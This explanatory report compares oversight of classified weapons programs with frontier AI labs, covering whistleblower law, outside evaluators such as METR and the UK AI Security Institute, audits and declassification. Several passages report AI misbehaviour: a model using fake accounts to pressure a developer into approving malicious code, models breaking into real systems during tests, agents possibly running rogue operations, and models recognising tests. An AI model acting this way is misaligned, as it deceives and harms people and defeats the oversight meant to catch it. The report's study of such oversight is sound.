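An SEC rule forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. The rule covers private companies as well as public ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.

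The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee can also include the secret in a lawsuit filed under seal. An employer that fails to mention this immunity in its NDAs cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees from the employee. Unlike a person with classified information, an engineer with trade secrets can show the evidence to a lawyer before deciding what to do.

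### Dangers that break no law

These private-sector protections mostly cover reports of suspected crimes or regulatory violations. Suppose an AI lab releases a model after learning that it can help amateurs make a toxin. If no law forbids the release and the lab has told investors the truth, an employee who warns the government may have little protection. State laws differ, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. California's general law covers reports of illegal acts, while New York's also covers reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety.

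The classified system is broader on this point, because Presidential Policy Directive 19 protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. British employment law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, so Google DeepMind's London staff may have protection that colleagues in California lack. But that law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

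In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the gap a public issue in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They asked companies to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They also wanted protection for employees who revealed confidential information about risks publicly after other channels had failed. That last request went further than anything US law offers to people with clearances. OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

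The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported their allegations that the agreements could penalize staff for going to federal regulators and made them waive whistleblower awards. The Monolith case was a clear precedent for the allegation about awards. But the SEC has not disclosed any action against OpenAI, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports employees of AI companies.

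### New rules for AI labs

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that a lab's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the work breaks no other law. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed causes, such as a model that helps with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

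This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across the results while fixing a database might not. Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their directors every quarter. An employee who suffers a reprisal can sue.

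The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. Under the directive, a person may go to the press if authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But the directive leaves national laws on classified information in place, so a government could still prosecute an employee for revealing a state secret.

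US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. The bill went to committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

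Labs have also written their own rules. The policy OpenAI (2026) published in January lets staff report safety concerns anonymously and go to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI's compliance team can send a concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. But under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation, and the team may conclude that the right people have already made the decision. When announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

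In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report violations anonymously to the executive in charge, and to create a process for taking those reports to the board. These promises mainly cover breaches of Anthropic's own rules, which the company can rewrite.

The Information reported that OpenAI revised its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because they feared exposing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act weakens that objection because it already allows confidential reports of suspected violations. AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even inside the company.

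### A capability missing from a safety report

Suppose an engineer at a large California lab tests a new model and finds that it can break into the control systems of a power grid. The lab's published safety report says the model gives attackers no significant help. The engineer believes managers left the result out on purpose.

The engineer can start with the lab's anonymous channel, though it offers little anonymity if only four people saw the test. The engineer can instead go straight to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the omission may break the law. If it does, even an engineer whose job SB 53 does not cover has some protection, because California's general law protects reports of illegal acts. The trade secret immunity would let the engineer attach the test results. The engineer could also go to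 the SEC if the lab's report misled investors. Sending the results to a journalist would probably breach the NDA.

If the lab had built the model for an intelligence agency and the agency had classified the test results, the engineer could not send them to the attorney general of California, who has no authority to receive them. The engineer would instead go to the agency's inspector general, and would have a strong case that the matter was an urgent concern if the agency had given the misleading report to Congress.

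| Stage | Private model | Classified model |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Manager or the lab's anonymous channel | Supervisor or inspector general |
| Reaching an outsider | Directly to the attorney general or a federal agency | To the intelligence committees, normally after the inspector general's review |
| Time limits | Monthly updates from the lab; none for the attorney general | 14 days for the inspector general and seven for the agency head; none for security directions |
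| Showing the evidence to a lawyer | Allowed in confidence | Only with a clearance and government permission |
| If the employer retaliates | Lawsuit | Agency appeal, then possibly a panel whose advice the agency can reject |
| Going to the press | Possible lawsuit over the NDA | Possible prison sentence |

A complaint from a private lab reaches an outsider faster than one from a classified program, but that outsider may have less power to act. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which a large lab can easily afford. If a complaint about a classified program reaches an intelligence committee, the committee can question the agency's leaders in secret and press Congress to cut the program's funding.

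## How outsiders review secret work

Outsiders who review an organization's secret work can find problems that no insider has been willing to report. In classified programs, these reviewers hold clearances, and some have a legal right to see the work. Reviewers of AI labs usually sign a contract with the lab and see what it agrees to show them.

### Reviewers with clearances

Congressional committees have the strongest powers. Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," although the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to the eight congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight. The armed services committees oversee weapons programs. Committee staff need clearances. A committee can question officials, subpoena records and press for budget cuts. The Constitution also protects members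 from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the record.

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Its staff searched more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. CIA employees improperly searched the staff's computer files, and the agency's director apologized in 2014. That December the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about how well its methods worked. The full report remains secret. Few outsiders have examined an intelligence program in such detail, but the summary appeared almost six years after President Obama ended the program.

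The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has auditors with security clearances. In 2018 it reported that military testers had found serious computer vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons then under development. In one test, two people took control of a weapon system within a day. The public report did not name the weapons, so readers could not tell which had the worst problems. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, and a 2011 directive generally keeps its auditors away from core intelligence work.

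Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people nearby to more than 100 times the department's radiation guideline. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory began removing flammable material and strengthening the building. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to some facilities and documents, and Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right of access.

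JASON, a group of several dozen scientists, has advised the US government on secret technical problems since 1960. Most members are university professors with clearances. Members choose who joins, but government agencies pay for the studies, set the questions and decide what to release. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on the plutonium cores of warheads and concluded that most types would last at least a century, about twice the earlier estimates. The Energy Department published the finding, which weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to make new cores.

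JASON's sponsors can also stop paying. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped the group in 2002 after JASON refused to admit members the agency had proposed. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract that other agencies used to order studies. Both times, another government office took over as sponsor.

### The Drell panel

In the spring of 1990 the public learned that the weapons laboratories were worried about two types of nuclear weapon. The laboratories had advised the government to keep a short-range missile called the SRAM-A off bombers waiting on runways, and to modify artillery shells urgently. The government acted on both warnings. The House and Senate armed services committees then asked for an independent review of the whole stockpile.

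Three physicists carried out the review. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel, which also included John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They received formal briefings and could use Restricted Data. In December 1990 the House Armed Services Committee published their general findings as *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. A separate secret section discussed individual weapons in detail.

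The panel could judge the weapons against numerical standards. Since 1968 the government had required that the chance of faulty components setting off a warhead prematurely be no more than one in a billion during its life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. There was no such limit on the chance of scattering plutonium, which could happen without a nuclear explosion if a fire or crash set off the conventional explosive around the core.

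The panel's most specific public criticism concerned that risk in the W88 submarine warhead. Its designers had not used insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident than conventional high explosive but has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. The warheads also sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel asked the government to decide quickly, while a factory shutdown had halted production, whether to redesign the missile. It also recommended dedicated "red teams" to look for dangers in each weapon. If they could not settle a dispute with the designers, the teams would be able to go directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

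Many of the hazards soon disappeared. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took bombers off alert and ordered nuclear artillery shells eliminated, and the Air Force later retired the SRAM-A. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the panel's concerns were mostly settled by 1995, largely through retirements. The end of the Cold War would probably have brought many of these changes anyway. The W88 is a better test of the panel's influence, and the panel had less success with it. The government kept the design and again used conventional high explosive when it refurbished the warheads decades later.

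Still, the panel is the best example of cleared review because Congress chose experts who could understand the secrets, gave them access and published their criticism of a specific new weapon, the W88. Readers could follow the argument without learning how to build the weapon.

### Eleven years without a repair

Earlier reviews of the same weapons had failed to bring prompt fixes. The House Armed Services Committee report says that officials identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. A task group called the delay "distressing" in 1985, and another panel warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. The Drell panel found that some serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade.

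Two standing groups already reviewed weapon safety, but an officer from the service that would use the weapon always chaired them. Most of the members worked for that service, so a member who delayed a weapon could damage their career. The Drell panel called this a conflict of interest. It also noted that the Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or only temporarily filled for more than three years.

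These reviewers held clearances and knew about the hazards, but they depended on the military. Classification made that dependence more harmful, because independent scientists could not examine the designs and voters did not know that a repair was overdue. The Drell panel had the advantage of starting work after the danger had become public.

### How evaluators get into an AI lab

No general law gives outside evaluators a right to inspect a frontier AI lab. Congress can subpoena a company's records even if they contain trade secrets, but no congressional committee routinely reviews unreleased models. Outsiders therefore need a lab's consent to examine it regularly.

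METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, does much of the outside review of AI labs' secret work. It did its early work for labs under NDAs and without the access it needed for a full evaluation. By October 2025, when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic was showing it unredacted drafts and other private material.

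In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents could run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue operations of this kind but could not have made them hard to shut down.

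METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which private evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts. They could also withdraw without public notice, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). The public therefore knows that four companies finished the exercise, but not whether any others started it and withdrew.

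In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees, which it had promised the month before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of its models' design. METR may publicly criticize a redaction without revealing the removed information.

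METR took no payment for its first assessment under this closer access, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially, and Accenture appears to fit those criteria poorly.

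METR's independence is also open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The second objection is more serious because METR could reduce its social ties but cannot give itself a legal right to continue if Anthropic ends the arrangement. Ending it would embarrass Anthropic, since the arrangement is so publicized.

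### METR's October 2026 review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its July models posed a "low" risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In February it had called the risk "very low," according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR published its response to the misalignment section on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and calls itself "relatively lightweight." The reviewers had started before the new access terms, so Anthropic could still veto or redact their text. It did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

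The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. If the next model is much more capable, their main reason for calling the risk low may no longer apply, even if the safeguards stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were also not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's report would reveal a higher risk if a model posed one.

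METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring, which is meant to catch models behaving badly, after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version of its report. Anyone who read only that version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. METR could correct that impression without describing the examples, but readers had to trust its judgment because they could not check how serious the examples were.

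METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence but found Anthropic's own case inadequate. The case relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response. Outsiders can easily correct such an error when they see the underlying answers, but they would find it almost impossible to detect from a published summary.

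### Deeper access and more redactions

METR's next assessment was much more extensive. Bot Mutiny reported that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

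This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

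The October review had no redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The November assessment had many, but METR saw far more commercially valuable information that time, and an evaluator that is shown more may have to leave more out of its report.

Access also showed that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. The company's public report said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. One private indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number but sounded more certain and more reassuring than the private version. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),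 agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose a problem. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While assembling records for METR in August, it found transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

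Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants labs to publish evidence so that many researchers can develop standards, and fears that private reviews will replace published evidence with opaque judgments. The Drell panel already had a standard, since it could compare a warhead's risk with a one-in-a-million limit, even if the calculations were rough. METR has to decide what "low" risk means as well as whether a model meets that standard.

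### Government testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and Anthropic does not pay or choose its staff. But labs give it access voluntarily, and it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

In 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute published its own account of the incident. It and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was that the newer models had been trained better.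 The other was that they had recognized the test, in which case their good behavior would be weak evidence of how they act in ordinary use.

The public could follow this disagreement because the institute had published its own findings. But a government tester can keep its findings secret on national security grounds, and the United States now tests models under a framework it has not released.

### The Illinois audit

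Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

Illinois's AI safety law requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that does not depend on the result. The lab still chooses and pays the auditor, as public companies do with their accountants, so an auditor may be reluctant to risk losing a valuable client.

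The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents (WSGR Data Advisor), but it can impose confidentiality rules. The public will get a redacted version of the audit report. No state body has an explicit right to the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026), but the developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

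The audit is also narrower than METR's review. It checks whether a lab obeyed the act, followed its own published safety framework, and has internal controls that work. A lab with weak safety rules could follow them and pass. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Whether a classified program gets better scrutiny

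| | Cleared review | METR at Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Strong for Congress and the nuclear safety board; none for JASON | None | None | Yes, from 2028 |
| Depth of access | Can include weapon designs and agency records | Internal tools, data and interviews | Mainly the models | Whatever the audit reasonably requires |
| Independence | Varies; sponsors pay JASON and choose its subjects | No fee, but Anthropic controls access | Government funding | Lab chooses and pays the auditor |
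| Power to compel change | Congress can cut funding; other reviewers only recommend | None | None | Attorney general can seek fines |
| Public reporting | Often a summary; sometimes nothing | Conclusions, with some evidence removed | Institute decides, within secrecy law | Summary and redacted report |

A classified program can therefore get better scrutiny than a private one, as the nuclear stockpile did from the Drell panel. Congress could demand the design of a warhead and refuse to pay for it. METR could do neither with an Anthropic model, and a less cooperative lab could refuse to give METR any access. But the classified system has this advantage only when somebody uses those powers. Between 1973 and 1984, officials with clearances knew how to make nuclear weapons safer but did not begin the repairs. METR, by contrast, published a criticism of Anthropic's evidence within about two months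 of the company's August report.

Unlike weapons programs, private labs also face testing by people without a clearance. Once a lab sells access to a model, university researchers, competitors and hobbyists can test it and can usually publish what they find. They cannot test models that the lab uses only internally, or see its training records or monitoring failures, so the public depends on the few evaluators the lab lets in to examine these.

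## How secrets end

Most people can judge secret work only after the secrecy ends. Classified records have several legal routes to release, all of them slow. A company's trade secret has no end date, and the company can often destroy the records that would show what it knew.

### Set dates and the 25-year rule

Each classification under Executive Order 13526 comes with a date or event that ends it. If a classification guide gets that date or event wrong, the mistake spreads to many documents. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that one of the nine guides inspectors examined that fiscal year did not properly specify when secrecy would end.

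The order also has a general deadline, known as automatic declassification. Records with permanent historical value become unclassified on December 31 of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies may exempt nine kinds of information, such as intelligence sources, codes and war plans still in effect. Most exempt information has a second deadline at 50 years. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, or longer with special permission.

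Declassification takes a lot of work. Agencies review records before the deadline to claim exemptions, and one document may contain several agencies' secrets. Archivists may also hold back an unclassified record because it contains private information about living people. The State Department has more old cables than people can read, so in 2022 it began testing artificial intelligence to help review them. By June 2024 this process had covered 450,000 cables.

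Records from 2001, including many about the September 11 attacks, reach the 25-year deadline on December 31, 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends giving priority to two sets of papers from the commission that investigated the attacks. One is a 7,000-word summary of intelligence on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan from the three years before the attacks. The other contains 17 interview transcripts, including those with the president and vice president. The commission wanted the public to see these papers. But Congress created the board only to give advice, and the president does not have to follow it.

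### Requests and appeals

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document through a procedure called mandatory declassification review. The agency may refuse if it reviewed the same document within the past two years. A requester who loses can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments, the National Archives and the White House.

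The panel often overrules agencies, but it decides very few cases. In fiscal 2024 it ruled on 14 appeals covering 33 documents:

| Panel's decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept secret | 7 | 38 |

The panel released at least part of 26 documents that agencies had refused to open further. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so these results do not show that agencies are wrong about most secrets. One appeal, whose number suggests it arrived in 2014, concerned papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961. Agencies had withheld the papers in full, and the panel released all of them.

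About 1,200 appeals were still waiting. The panel received 34 new ones during the year and closed another 44 without a ruling, because they were ineligible or the requester had withdrawn. At that pace, it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. People with clearances can also challenge a classification from inside the government. The panel received only one such appeal that year, from the National Security Agency, and upheld the classification.

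Requesters can instead use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to ask for federal agency records. Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified information, but a requester who is refused can sue, and a judge can read the documents in private. Judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm, so the appeals panel may be better for a requester who can wait. Agencies ordinarily have 20 working days to answer a request, but about 267,000 requests were overdue at the end of fiscal 2024.

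### Why nuclear secrets escape the deadline

The 25-year rule does not apply to Restricted Data, because the rule comes from an executive order and a statute protects the data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Department of Energy can release the data only after deciding that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security." The Defense Department must also agree if the information mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Neither department has a deadline for deciding, and the appeals panel has no authority over the decision.

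The two departments can also move information about military use into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the category's name, this information is still classified and exempt from the 25-year rule. It has included the size of the US nuclear stockpile, which the Obama administration published in 2010. The first Trump administration stopped publishing it in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021.

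Nuclear secrets slow the release of other records too. After officials found Restricted Data in old files that agencies had opened to the public, Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring page-by-page checks of records that might contain it.

Declassification can reveal how close a secret program came to disaster. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Pentagon said there had been no chance of a nuclear explosion. The journalist Eric Schlosser later used FOIA to obtain a 1969 assessment by Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories. Jones wrote that one low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe." The physicist Ralph Lapp had published a similar account in 1962, but readers could not check it against an official document until 2013. The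 military had long retired that type of bomb by then, so the evidence came too late to affect decisions about carrying it on bombers.

### What a company may destroy

Jones's assessment survived for 44 years partly because federal agencies need the National Archives' approval to destroy records. Companies have no comparable general duty, but tax, employment and safety laws require them to keep certain records, and they must preserve evidence when they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

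Outside those limits, a company may delete its records on a schedule. In 2005, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shredded documents about its client Enron. The Court noted that businesses commonly adopt such schedules partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers ordinarily do nothing wrong by telling staff to follow them. An AI lab could therefore delete the results of a worrying test after two years if no investigation, lawsuit, contract or specific law required it to keep them.

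| | Information classified by executive order | Restricted Data | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Usually 25 years for historical records | None | None |
| Duty to keep the records | Until the National Archives approves destruction | Same, for government records | Only under specific laws, contracts or the threat of a lawsuit |
| Public right to request release | Yes, with an appeal to the panel or a court | Yes, but the panel cannot hear an appeal | None, unless a government agency has a copy |

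### How company secrets come out

Lawsuits can expose a company's files long after the events they describe. In 1999 Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying, sued the chemical company DuPont. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 110,000 pages about PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. The documents showed that the company had studied the chemical's health effects for decades. Bilott sent evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle claims that it had failed to report what it knew.

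That outcome required somebody to suspect harm and sue. Judges often order the parties to keep each other's documents confidential, and many cases settle before a trial makes the evidence public.

In bankruptcy, a secret usually passes to a new owner without becoming public. A trustee can sell a failed company's formulas or code, and a judge must protect trade secrets in the court file if the owner asks. But the trustee also takes control of the company's confidential communications with its lawyers and may reveal them, even if the former managers would not have.

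Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their material risks and file important contracts. They may black out immaterial details that they treat as private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask to see the full text. Companies reveal other secrets by choice when they apply for patents, because the Patent Office publishes most applications after 18 months. Regulators can also force disclosure, for example by requiring a manufacturer to list a product's ingredients.

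### Company secrets in government files

A company's secret can stay secret even when the government has a copy. FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone outside the government. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authorization.

The Supreme Court broadened Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received through the food stamp program. For decades, many courts had let agencies withhold such information only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily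 and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Three justices would still have required that disclosure cause some genuine harm.

Suppose an AI lab gives a federal agency test results showing that its model can help design a pathogen, and the agency promises confidentiality. If a journalist asks for the results, the agency could probably withhold them as commercial information under FOIA's Exemption 4 without showing that a competitor would benefit. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding records, but courts have disagreed about what that means for company secrets. Exemption 4 has no 25-year limit.

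### The ten-year limit on chemical secrets

Chemical regulation has a rare corporate counterpart to automatic declassification. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies must give the EPA information about their chemicals and can ask it to keep some of that information confidential. Amendments passed in June 2016 limit most new confidentiality claims to ten years. A company can get up to ten more years if it applies at least 30 days before the claim expires and shows that it still needs secrecy. The act does not limit the number of extensions.

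The exceptions cover much of what a chemical company would most want to hide. EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* lists manufacturing processes, customers and suppliers, production volumes and the full composition of mixtures among the information whose protection never expires under this rule. The deadline matters more for the identity of a chemical already on the market. The ten years for protecting that identity run from the first approved claim by any company, so a competitor that files later may get less time.

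On April 23, 2026, the EPA published its first list of expiring confidentiality claims, which had 294 entries, according to *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reported that the agency expected the deadlines to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027. Officials said they were "scrambling" to finish the online system for extension requests.

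The first claims reached their deadline on June 22. A week later, Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *TSCA Mid-Year Update* that claims had begun to expire. It is too early to say how much the public will learn. A company that misses the deadline loses its protection, and the agency may then publish the information but does not have to.

Delays at the EPA prolong secrecy, as they do at the classification appeals panel. Staff must review every request to extend a confidentiality claim, and the information stays protected until they finish, according to the agency's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). EPA figures already show a large backlog, with 17,364 confidentiality cases under review.

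Companies have also resisted much narrower disclosure. A judge in a lawsuit by the Environmental Defense Fund ordered the agency to give the group about 84 unredacted filings on new chemicals, with restrictions on their use. The chemical company Arkema sued to keep its filings out, and the court postponed the March 2026 deadline to July. Duvall and colleagues expected further delay.

### Redactions in AI safety documents

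New state laws require frontier AI labs to publish documents about catastrophic risks but let them remove trade secrets first. California's SB 53 permits redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Labs also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but California's public records law does not cover these reports or summaries.

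*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh 2025) analyzed the California bill and similar ones in New York, Michigan and Illinois shortly before California's became law. None of the bills gave the state a procedure for contesting a redaction. A lab could therefore remove a whole safety test from its report if a competitor could copy the test from a short description. It could also remove something merely embarrassing, because usually nobody would check its claim that the material was a trade secret.

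The bill for New York's RAISE Act at least let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for an unredacted copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 under an agreement to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such provision. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and still allows trade secret redactions.

Hattingh proposes barring labs from redacting a trade secret if disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the lab manages them. A lab could still remove details that would help someone build a weapon. The Toxic Substances Control Act is a partial precedent, since it generally denies confidentiality to health and safety studies while protecting details of manufacturing processes.

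A public-interest exception might conflict with the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. Monsanto had given the EPA data about its pesticides, and a 1978 law let the agency disclose some of it. The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

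- From 1972 to 1978, the law had guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking.
- After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in order to sell pesticides. Disclosing that data was not a taking.

The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation, although Hattingh writes incorrectly that it struck down part of the law. A state would be less comfortable relying on compensation if the secret were an AI training method worth billions of dollars.

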